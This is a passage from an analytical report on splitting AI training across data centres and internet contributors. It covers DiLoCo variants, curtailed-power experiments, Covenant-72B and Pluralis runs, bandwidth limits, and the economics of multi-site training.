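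California's curtailed output in 2024 averaged about 390 MW over the year, less than the average spare capacity of one plant on Epoch AI's list. A 10 GW run lasting 100 days would need 24 million MWh, or seven years of curtailed output at that rate. A 100-day run at 100 MW, about the size of the largest known so far, would need only 7% of one year's curtailed output, but that energy arrives in bursts.

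Wiesner and colleagues built a system that trains during such bursts, using three sites with four Nvidia A100 chips each. When the signal for a region indicates surplus power, a coordinator starts the site assigned to that region and sends it the latest model. If only one site is active, it trains alone. If two or more are active, they train separately for ten minutes at a time, and the coordinator then averages their models, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. If no region has a surplus, training stops.

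The test model had 561 million parameters and trained on 12.8 billion tokens. Wiesner and colleagues replayed grid data beginning on 11 January 2026 for northern California, northern Texas, South Australia and Germany. They counted a region as having surplus power when one more megawatt-hour of demand there would have caused less than 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. Germany never met this condition during the test, so only three sites took part.

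| | One site, continuous | Two sites, continuous | Only in surplus periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 17.8 hours | 11.1 hours | 14.6 hours |
| Final perplexity (lower is better) | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Energy | 36.0 kWh | 36.1 kWh | 37.7 kWh |

The interrupted run ended with slightly worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than the single-site run, so stopping and moving the work did little harm at this scale. The interrupted run drew about 97% of its electricity during surplus periods. Wiesner and colleagues estimate that its operation emitted 1.38 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 5–12% of the 11.4–27.1 kilograms for training continuously in a single region.

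The saving is hypothetical because the sites were not necessarily in the regions whose data they followed, and they did not draw the wasted power. The emissions signal is also a proxy. A low value suggests that wind or solar farms have output to spare, but Wiesner and colleagues say that researchers have not settled which signals correspond to real reductions. The estimate leaves out the emissions from making the chips, which would matter more if a developer bought extra hardware and used it only part of the time.

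The experiment looks much worse on cost. One site needed 17.8 hours, so three sites running continuously and without losses could have finished in about 5.9 hours. They took 14.6 hours, so they did about 40% of the work they were capable of. That is less than half the 85% threshold for new chips, even though Wiesner and colleagues chose the regions for their frequent surpluses. The published timeline runs from 17:05 to 08:48 the next day, nearly 16 hours, so the true share may be slightly lower. The electricity for the whole run would have cost about $2.30 at $60 per MWh.

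Some of the lost time came from the software. In each ten-minute round, the chips spent about 115 seconds exchanging models or restarting the program instead of training. Low-communication methods that exchange data in the background could remove much of this lost time. The gaps between surplus periods would remain, and a developer could fill them only by paying for ordinary power or renting the chips to someone else.

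### Adding learners when chips are free

Google tested a more practical arrangement, in which part of the cluster always runs and extra learners join when chips are free. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes scavenging experiments in which four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens. Another one to 12 learners joined for half of the computation, to imitate a daily cycle in which more chips are free at night. The total computation was the same in every run.

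If adding learners causes no delay, the first half of the computation takes half the original time, and the second half goes faster in proportion to the number of learners. With an extra share $s$ of learners, the ideal time relative to a run without any extra is

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1+s}$$

| Extra learners | Reported time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Ideal time | Reported time, data parallelism | Part of the run with extra learners |
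|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 33% |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 20% |

All four reported times for Decoupled DiLoCo equal the ideal ones, apart from rounding. They look like calculations, because Google's team does not say it timed the runs and a real system would probably show at least a small delay. They show what the method could achieve if joining and leaving caused no delay.

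The times for data parallelism do include the delays from sending the model to new learners and synchronising over slow links. Judging by the figures, each step with extra learners took between 1.4 and 2.4 times as long as a normal one. With one, two or four extra learners, the run would have finished later than with none. Google assumed that nobody had reserved bandwidth for the extra sites, so a developer with dedicated fibre would lose less time.

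Google actually trained the models behind the quality results. Average text scores stayed between 60.6 and 61.3, and vision scores between 45.2 and 47.2, with no clear trend as learners joined. Error was at most 0.09% higher with up to four extra learners and 0.23% higher with 12. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo's losses, 0.23% more error is equivalent to training with about 5% less computation. That is a small loss if training does finish 38% sooner.

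Google also tried keeping the number of steps fixed, so that extra learners added computation instead of saving time, but this was a worse use of them. With 12 extra learners, the run used 2.5 times as much computation, yet error fell by only 1.3% and text scores hardly changed.

Large models would make it harder for a site to join or rejoin a training run. The site must first copy about three times as much data as the model itself contains. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* allows 24 steps for this before the rest of the run has to wait. For a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers and five-second steps, the site would need about 400 Gbps to finish copying in time. Over the 5 Gbps that Google had between some regions, the transfer would take nearly three hours, whereas California's first surplus period in Wiesner and colleagues' test lasted about two. Sites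 on intermittent power would therefore need much faster links than low-communication training normally requires.

The economics are also better in this experiment than at a wind farm, because the surplus is chips rather than power. A company that bought its chips to serve users has already justified their cost. If demand falls at night, it can train on the idle chips for little more than the price of electricity, even if they are available only 20% of the time.

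### Inference and rollouts as rival uses

Inference competes with training for firm surplus power and is easier to spread across sites. Each request is independent, so a company can serve users from many medium-sized sites without fast links between them. The sites also do not need to be near the users. Epoch AI estimates that shorter distances within a network like its 10 GW design would save at most about 25 milliseconds, while users often wait seconds for an answer to begin. A utility with 400 MW to spare could therefore find a buyer that has no interest in distributed training.

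The drawback is that users expect an answer at any hour. During a cut, the company must send their requests to another site with free chips, or use batteries or generators. It can more easily postpone background work, such as producing synthetic training data, testing models or generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. Wiesner and colleagues suggest all three as uses for curtailed power.

Background work suits surplus power better than pretraining does. If a rollout site loses power, it loses at most its unfinished answers, and it needs only the current parameters to resume. A developer with one large campus and several smaller sites on interruptible connections would probably keep pretraining at the campus and generate rollouts at the smaller sites. Those sites would still need power most of the time, because an idle chip costs the same whatever work it is used for.

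## Could many small contributors on the internet match a frontier developer?

Many small contributors probably could not match a frontier developer this decade. Covenant-72B used the most computation of any internet-scale pretraining run documented here, but only about 1/1,000 as much as xAI used for Grok 4. Its benchmark scores are close to those of a centrally trained model that used slightly more computation, so slow connections do not necessarily make a model much worse. Getting enough chips is harder, and only about 160 contributed to each update. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that internet-scale training would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years if both kept growing at their recent rates. The computation used in the largest internet-scale run has since grown less than twofold, far short of the 20-fold yearly growth that the calculation assumes.

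### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet-scale training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If the frontier is $G$ times ahead, and the yearly growth factors are $g_i$ for internet-scale training and $g_f$ for the frontier, the two meet after

$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log (g_i / g_f)}$$

years. A gap of 1,000 gives five years, and Epoch AI's five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. The result depends far more on the growth rates than on the gap.

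| Gap | Internet-scale growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 20-fold | 5-fold | 5 |
| 10,000-fold | 20-fold | 5-fold | 6.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 6-fold | 5-fold | 38 |

The 20-fold rate is a poor guide to future growth because the growth started from almost nothing. Epoch AI's figures imply that the largest run in 2020 used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in under an hour. A few dozen good machines were enough to produce most of the growth since then, but the next 1,000-fold increase would take tens of thousands of machines.

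Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate an upper limit on the computing power that small contributors could provide. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around the size of GPT-4's. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

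If internet-scale training grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's size, it would reach the first ceiling in about 15 months and the second in just under three years. Epoch AI says the growth could last three to six years, but under these ceilings it would have to be slower to last that long. Frontier training runs would also keep growing, so catching up after five years would take a run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 500 times the Bitcoin ceiling. Epoch AI also concludes that internet-scale training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

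Both comparisons may overstate what a decentralised training run could achieve. Folding@home's volunteers can work on separate simulations, whereas contributors to a training run must keep merging their results. Bitcoin's chips can do only one kind of calculation and cannot train a model, so Bitcoin's size shows how much money a decentralised network can attract but not how many useful chips it could gather. Bitcoin also pays miners for answers that anyone can check almost instantly, whereas contributors to a training run would submit gradients, which are much harder to check.

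The ceilings could also be too low, since they are based on precedents rather than physical limits. Consumer chips have improved since Folding@home's peak. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide in late 2025, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of them. If many of the rest stood idle for long periods, a network could in principle gather a frontier-sized cluster, though it would have to outbid everyone else who wanted those chips.

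### The record in 2026

The table gives the main pretraining runs. The FLOP figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
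| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | Pluralis | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Each contributor trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, then exchanged a heavily compressed update with the others, as in DiLoCo. At least 70 contributors took part over the run, but each round was limited to 20 and the average was 16.9.

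They compared the finished model with others on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The averages below are calculated from their scores. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters) | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 69.3 |
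| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 49.0 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2, which used 15% more computation. This is the best evidence that an internet-scale run can produce a respectable model. It doesn't show that the method preserves quality, because the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B finished its training on a selected mixture that included instructions, mathematics and code, which may have raised its scores enough to hide any loss in quality caused by the method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled.

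After further training as a chat assistant, Covenant-72B followed instructions better than K2's chat version (64.7 against 45.5 on IFEval) but did worse on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0 on GSM8K). *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

Consilience shows that a large amount of computation does not guarantee a good model. Nous Research trained it on Psyche, a network that coordinates contributors through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The model scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company calls the run a proof that the method works and says it will now concentrate on performance.

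Psyche's later result is more encouraging. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company post-trained two versions of a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model, one with centralised training and one on 24 Psyche nodes in scattered data centres. The Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests, and its throughput matched that of centralised training. However, the two versions used different optimisers, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the network. ByteDance had also done the pretraining, which takes far more data.

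Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 of the computation. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a demonstration that the system works and says Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 2 trillion tokens, which would take about seven years at the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second. Another company, 0G, advertises training at 107 billion parameters but presents its system as a framework, not a finished model.

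BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the community behind Covenant-72B's network planned to start training a trillion-parameter model in May. This is only a plan, and with Covenant-72B's computing power, training a dense model of that size on even 1 trillion tokens would take more than two years.

### How large is the gap now?

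Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,050 times as much as Covenant-72B, so the gap is almost the same as in Epoch AI's analysis. If developers have kept increasing the compute for their largest runs fivefold a year since Grok 4 without publishing the details, the true gap is closer to 10,000 times.

Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience, which Epoch AI had counted in December 2025. Growth of 20-fold a year would have raised the record about 15-fold by November 2026. One year is a short period to judge by, because each record depends on a single project, and a successful trillion-parameter run could restore the trend. But if growth stays below fivefold a year, internet-scale training will fall further behind frontier developers.

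The gap in computing power may also be wider than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre. But the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ with 20 peers, or roughly 1/4,000. The lower figure is more plausible, because 20 peers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each could not reach 9 × 10¹⁷ even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

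At Covenant-72B's rate per peer, matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 14,500 peers, or 116,000 B200s. If each peer processed as much text per step as Covenant-72B's did, the combined batch would be 5.7 billion tokens, five times the already doubtful batch size in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. If each peer processed less text per step, it would have less computing to do between exchanges. The model's quality would probably suffer too, as it tends to when more participants join a DiLoCo run.

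### How small were the contributors?

Most of these runs relied on data-centre chips rather than people's spare gaming computers. Each Covenant-72B peer needed at least eight B200s, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. Orion-100B ran on 48 rented A100s in five American data centres.

Pluralis comes closer to the idea of many small contributors. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer machines, took part in the company's 8.6-billion-parameter run over 40 days. However, a copy of Pluralis's public dashboard from partway through the run shows that the company itself was supplying 92% of the computing power. The contributors' 8% equalled little more than two H100s, though their share may have been higher at other times.

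Training Pluralis' earlier model, Node0-7.5B, involved more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* puts the training total at 36.6 billion tokens. That works out to about 1/300,000 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Matching Grok 4 would take millions of consumer chips. An RTX 3090, a popular gaming card, does about 36 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. Pluralis-8B's results imply that its network used 22% of peak speed. At that rate, a 100-day run would need about 7.5 million cards. Faster 16-bit arithmetic might halve the number.

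### Slow uploads

Home connections usually send data much more slowly than they receive it. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

The peers training Covenant-72B sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. They therefore sent 14 bits for every 64 parameters, 146 times less than the 2,048 bits needed to send all 64 as 32-bit numbers. Lidin and colleagues report that peers computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

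The published connection limits are 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads, which do not fit the reported timings. One compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 15.8 gigabits. Sending it at 110 Mbps would take 143 seconds, and receiving 19 others at 500 Mbps would take another ten minutes. The chips would then be busy only about 62% of the time. The timings make sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. The method may therefore need faster connections than the published limits, and most homes don't have them.

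### Splitting the model among small machines

A second problem with data parallelism for small contributors is that every peer must be able to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only a few layers. SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, adapts pipeline parallelism to unreliable computers. Each stage is a group of machines that hold copies of the same layers. Each piece of work can go to any available machine in the next stage, so faster machines receive more work and the others take over when one leaves.

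The method becomes more efficient as models get wider. A model's width, $d$, is the number of values that represent one token as it passes between layers. Doubling the width doubles the data that must cross each boundary, but it quadruples the computing within each layer, because the tables of parameters grow in both directions. For a stage with $L_s$ layers and traffic compressed by a factor of $c$, Avraham and colleagues give the relation

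$$\frac{\text{computation}}{\text{communication}} \propto \frac{L_s d^2}{d/c} = L_s\, d\, c$$

Doubling a model's width halves the bandwidth that chips of a given speed need, because computation grows faster than communication. This is called the square-cube law because, if the number of tokens in a batch also grows with the width, communication grows as the square of the width and computation as its cube.

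Even so, ordinary pipeline traffic is too heavy for home connections. Snewin calculates that sending the values for one 4,000-token passage from one layer of a 7.5-billion-parameter model to the next takes about five seconds at 100 Mbps. If each of the model's 32 layers were on a different machine, one forward pass would take nearly three minutes.

Pluralis' Protocol Models cut this traffic about 100-fold. They restrict the parameter tables so that the values crossing a boundary always lie in a small set of directions, which all the machines know. A machine then sends only the position along each direction, and the next one reconstructs the full values exactly. In Pluralis-8B, machines sent about 51 numbers instead of 5,120. The restriction could limit what the model learns, but Avraham and colleagues found that the model's training error stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference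 model. The model produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as H100s in a data centre.

The square-cube law reduces the bandwidth needed, but not the number of chips or the delay at each boundary between stages. Avraham and colleagues found that latency and the type of chip limited the speed of their run, while bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference. Wider models make a fixed delay easier to hide, but bigger models may need more stages, each of which adds a round trip. Mixture-of-experts models are a worse fit for small machines because each machine would have to store every expert in its layers.

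Small machines may be more useful in reinforcement learning, where they only have to generate answers, as in INTELLECT-2. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, 14 consumer Macs in four countries generated enough answers to keep one B200 GPU busy with training.

### Mixed hardware and members who leave

Machines on an open network differ greatly in speed. In Snewin's example, an older Nvidia T4 takes about five times as long as an RTX 3090 to process the same batch. Pluralis' software sends more work to faster machines. At first it gave new machines priority to measure their speed, but slow machines that kept joining and leaving held back the whole network. Pluralis fixed this by putting new machines at the back of the queue.

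Machines joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, or about one change every 45 minutes. A machine that joins has to download its part of the model while other machines keep updating it. A machine that leaves can interrupt the averaging that keeps copies of a stage in agreement. During the Node0 run, some machines could average with only a tenth of their peers, and their copies drifted apart.

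The newer system averages a small fraction of the parameters at a time, in the background, and accepts a partial result if a contributor leaves. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%. The system also keeps out weak machines, and contributors to Pluralis-8B needed a connection of at least 200 Mbps with a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis itself ran the first and last stages, so the network still relied on a dependable operator.

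### Trust and payment

A single company can assume that its own machines are set up to do the work. On an open network, a contributor might send random numbers to save effort, copy someone else's update or try to damage the model. Pluralis checks that each machine runs unmodified software, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification.

Covenant-72B tested peers' work by having a validator apply a peer's update and measure whether the model's predictions improved. Each peer had its own share of the data, and an update that helped more on other data than on that share earned a negative score. To save computing, the validator tested only a sample of peers in each round. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no peer could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates per round and 16.9 were used, so about 31% of submissions were left out. Some of that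 surplus was deliberate, to provide replacements for peers that dropped out.

Contributors with expensive chips also expect to be paid. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour per peer, 24 peers would have cost about $2.3 million over the run, which its timings suggest lasted roughly 80 days. The 14,500 peers needed to match Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion for 100 days, not counting any loss of quality or rejected work.

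Covenant-72B's network, Bittensor, pays in its own cryptocurrency, so its budget depends on the currency's price. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, reports that the founder of Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and sold about $10 million worth of the currency. Its price fell by 20–28%. Other members restarted the training networks from the public code, which suggests the system could survive the loss of its main developer. But a budget that can lose a quarter of its value in a day would make a billion-dollar run hard to plan.

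### Public policy

Many proposals for overseeing frontier AI assume that training takes place in large data centres. This changes little when one company trains across several sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even across several locations. Their sites are still large, and their chip purchases and fibre construction are visible. Scattered contributors are harder to count because no single owner or building has all the computing power. Epoch AI therefore expects internet-scale training to limit how small a model such rules can cover. Frontier training runs are at least 1,000 times larger than internet-scale ones, so this matters mainly for smaller, openly available models. Governments could track the size of the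 largest internet-scale runs to see whether that changes.

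## When does a developer gain by splitting a run?

A developer gains by splitting a run across several sites if waiting for one large site would take longer than the time splitting adds to training. If splitting slows a 100-day run by 5%, the developer gains when the large site would be ready more than 5 days after the smaller ones. With a 50% slowdown, the gap must be more than 50 days. New power connections can take years, so this condition is often easy to meet. But a developer can also pretrain on the largest existing site alone and use the others to serve users, run experiments or generate rollouts. This works until the largest site would take too long to train the model the developer wants.

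### How long is it worth waiting for one site?

Suppose a run would take $T$ days at one large site, which will be ready $d$ days later than a group of smaller sites with the same total number of chips. If splitting lengthens the run by a fraction $p$, the split run finishes first when

$$T(1+p) < d + T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > pT$$

The table applies this to a 100-day run, using slowdowns from earlier tests and estimates. For DiLoCo, it treats a loss of quality as extra training time.

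| Method | Slowdown | Split if the single site is later by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Full synchronisation, two sites 1,000 km apart (NVIDIA's test) | 4% | 4 days |
| Full synchronisation, 23 sites (Epoch AI's limit) | 5% | 5 days |
| DiLoCo, eight learners, loss measured at 2.4 billion parameters | 25% | 25 days |
| DiLoCo, eight learners, Epoch AI's estimate | 50% | 50 days |

Real delays can be far longer. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking connection requests. Developers who wanted to generate their own power faced waits of up to seven years for the most efficient type of gas turbine.

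However, $d$ is only how much sooner another site would get more power than the main campus would. If the main campus would wait four years and the other site three and a half, splitting saves at most six months. A developer may also find a quicker source of power for the main campus. At Abilene, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant and received it six days later. It then bought turbines derived from jet engines, which it could get sooner.

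Training can also start before a campus is complete. If a fraction $f$ of its chips are ready at the start and the rest arrive $d$ days later, partway through the run, the run takes $T + (1-f)d$ days. Splitting is faster only if $(1-f)d > pT$. With half the chips ready at the start, the delay needed to justify splitting doubles, to 10 days for a 5% slowdown and 100 days for a 50% one.

The calculation changes again if the developer plans a series of runs, because the slowdown recurs with each one while the wait for the single site happens only once. After $t$ days, the split cluster has done $t/(1+p)$ days' worth of work and the single site has done $t-d$. The single site catches up when

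$$t = \frac{d(1+p)}{p}$$

A single site that opens a year after a split cluster can still catch up in the total amount of training done. Counting from the split cluster's opening, this takes 21 years if splitting makes training take 5% longer, 5 years if it takes 25% longer and 3 years if it takes 50% longer. Chips may be worth running for only about five years, so a 50% slowdown would make the split cluster the worse investment over its lifetime, even though it would produce the first model sooner.

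### Engineering, permits and broken links

Splitting a run also takes engineering work. Epoch AI mentions more complex scheduling, synchronisation and checkpointing (saving the state of a run so that it can resume after a failure). Engineers can do much of this work while the sites are under construction, in which case it adds cost but no delay.

The choice of settings can matter more than the distance. Li and colleagues built a test system at Meta with spools of up to 500 km of fibre, to imitate distant buildings. In their tests and simulations, training ran up to 65% faster with the best configurations than with Meta's production settings. A developer who links two sites without such tuning could lose much more time than the 4% that NVIDIA measured.

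Splitting a run also makes debugging harder, especially with low-communication training. Li and colleagues say that in practice they consider only lossless methods, to avoid interfering with the work of the teams that tune and debug the models. If a DiLoCo model trains badly, engineers have to work out whether the data, the code or the merging of the copies is at fault. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the order of events also differs from run to run because the learners run at their own pace. Google's system records that order so that engineers can replay a run exactly.

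More sites also mean more permits, more construction crews and more chances of delay. Epoch AI expects one in five of its completion dates to be wrong by more than six months. If half of those errors are delays and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one site is more than six months late is about 91% for 23 sites, compared with 19% for two. With data parallelism, the developer can start without the late site and add it afterwards. It is harder to do without the fibre connecting the sites, and Epoch AI warns that permits for a network crossing state lines would be complex to arrange.

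Links can also fail during training. If each of the 23 links in Epoch AI's ring broke once a year and took 12 hours to repair, a run that stopped for every break would lose about 3% of its time. A ring can survive one break if the software sends the data the other way round, but two breaks at once split the sites into two groups. With low-communication training, both groups could keep working and merge their models later.

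### Will future methods need closer links?

Epoch AI calls centralised training more future-proof because a large campus can run any training method. A developer who builds ten small sites in 2027 is betting that the best training methods of 2030 will still suit those sites.

Some trends make that bet riskier. NVIDIA argues that mixture-of-experts models have made communication a larger part of pretraining because they need less computation for each token. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it sells the racks that handle the traffic, and most of the traffic can stay within a site. More generally, chip speeds are rising faster than network speeds, as Tom's Hardware reported from the Supercomputing 2026 conference. If bandwidth doesn't keep up, each site will have less time to exchange data while its chips are still computing.

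Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning and synthetic data favour scattered sites, but that a new advance could reverse this. A developer can reduce this risk by building a few large sites instead of many small ones. If a new method requires all the chips to be close together, a company with two 2 GW campuses can still use it on 2 GW, while one with ten 400 MW sites can use it on only 400 MW.

### Giving the other sites different work

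A company with several sites can keep its chips busy without splitting a run, by running other work at some of them. Microsoft says that training, once a single job, now includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. It built its Fairwater network to allocate this work among its sites as needed. Most of these workloads can run far from the main campus.

Suppose a developer has 4 GW of computing power, half of it at one campus. If it uses similar amounts of power for training and inference, as OpenAI and Google do, it can serve all its users from the smaller sites and keep the whole 2 GW campus for training. Splitting the pretraining run across sites would then gain nothing unless the developer took chips away from serving users.

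The arrangement becomes less attractive as the largest site's share of the chips shrinks. If that site has a fraction $f$ of the chips available for pretraining, a run that would take $T$ days on all of them takes $T/f$ days at that site alone. Splitting is faster if $1+p < 1/f$.

| Share of available chips at the largest site | Time there for a run needing 100 days on all chips | Splitting is faster if it adds less than |
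|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 days | 25% |
| 50% | 200 days | 100% |
| 25% | 400 days | 300% |
| 10% | 1,000 days | 900% |

At 80%, even a moderate loss from DiLoCo would cancel the benefit of splitting. At 25%, splitting is much better, and the length of the single-site run is close to 14 or 15 months, EPRI's limit for a worthwhile run.

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites fall between these cases. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the Atlanta site has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s. The site has about 63% of the two sites' combined power. A run that would take 100 days on both sites with no loss from splitting would take about 158 days in Atlanta alone. If Microsoft lost only the 4% that NVIDIA did, splitting would save about 54 days.

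That saving assumes both sites are otherwise free. OpenAI probably uses the Atlanta site, according to Epoch AI, and it also has users to serve. Atlanta alone is also big enough for a very large run. At 35% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, its chips would take about three weeks to repeat the computation used to train Grok 4. This helps explain why developers can own chips in many places and still pretrain in one.

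A developer short of time can also train a smaller model. It could halve the computation by making both the model and its training data about 30% smaller. It might then recover some of the lost ability through reinforcement learning, using rollouts from the other sites. This compromise is reasonable while competitors face the same limits, but it puts the developer at a disadvantage if a competitor has a much larger campus, or links several sites and trains a larger model.

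A developer therefore has reason to split a pretraining run, rather than use its other sites for different work, when the run needs more computing power than the largest campus can supply in an acceptable time. Splitting may also make sense if the smaller sites run out of other valuable work, for example because demand from users falls. Adding their chips to the run would then displace little of value, so even an inefficient split might be worthwhile.

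### Hardware failures

Some developers may want to split a run even if one campus has all the power they need. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* applies the CAP theorem, a principle from database design, to training. Under the theorem, a system whose parts lose contact can't both keep every copy of its data identical and keep every part working. Decoupled DiLoCo gives up the identical copies that ordinary data parallelism maintains so that most of the chips can keep working.

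Whether splitting a run is worthwhile depends on the size of the cluster. In Google's simulation, eight learners did 11% more useful work than one elastic cluster at 150,000 chips, 20% more at 300,000 and 36% more at 600,000. If merging eight learners wastes as much computation as the 25% estimate implies, splitting becomes worthwhile somewhere between 300,000 and 600,000 chips.

More reliable hardware would raise that threshold. Meta's Muse runs had less than a fifth as many interruptions per chip as Google assumed. At Meta's rate, the break-even point would be between about 1.6 million and 3.2 million chips, more than the million that Meta plans for Prometheus. If the loss of quality disappears in larger models, as Google's results suggest it might, a developer would gain by using eight learners at any of these sizes.

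Two learners are a safer choice. In Google's simulation, two learners did 7% more useful work than one cluster when the run used 150,000 chips, and 21% more when it used 1.2 million. Charles and colleagues measured no loss of quality with two learners in models of 2.4 billion parameters or more. A developer could run both learners on one campus or one at each of two sites.

Engineers can also make a single cluster less fragile. The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA* describes MRC, a system that spreads each transfer over hundreds of network paths. MRC routes around a broken link or switch within microseconds, whereas conventional networks can take seconds or tens of seconds to recover. OpenAI says it restarted four switches while training a recent frontier model without coordinating with the teams running the jobs. MRC doesn't keep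 a run going when a chip fails, so it provides only part of the protection against failures that independent learners offer. But OpenAI already uses it at Abilene and the Fairwater sites, and it doesn't change how the model learns.

### Older chips

Independent learners also make it easier to combine different generations of chips. The Arizona campus that Microsoft built for OpenAI gained newer generations as it grew. According to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Microsoft finished a building of H100s there in 2023, one of H200s in 2024 and two of newer GB200s in 2025. The four buildings hold about 130,000 chips, and each could run as a separate learner.

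Synchronous training can also handle differences in chip speed if they are steady, because slower chips can take a smaller share of each batch. Decoupling helps more when speeds change unpredictably.

Old chips also do much less work per megawatt than new ones, so a developer with a limited grid connection would rather replace them than keep them for a large run. Reusing them makes sense while new chips are hard to get, or at a site the developer isn't ready to refit.

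### When did forecasters expect single sites to fall short?

| Forecaster | Date | Expectation | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2024 | Training at one site was near its limit | Known frontier pretraining is still within single metropolitan areas |
| Mark Russinovich, Microsoft | October 2024 | Training across sites is inevitable, but possibly years away | Microsoft has linked two regions but named no model trained across them |
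| Epoch AI | 2025 | Single sites up to 1 GW, networks of sites above 10 GW | Two single campuses exceed 1 GW |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team | April 2026 | Training that continues through failures will become necessary | Google's published test between regions used a 12-billion-parameter model |
| Li and colleagues, Meta | May 2026 | Power will force runs to expand across regions | Meta trains on over 100,000 chips across buildings |

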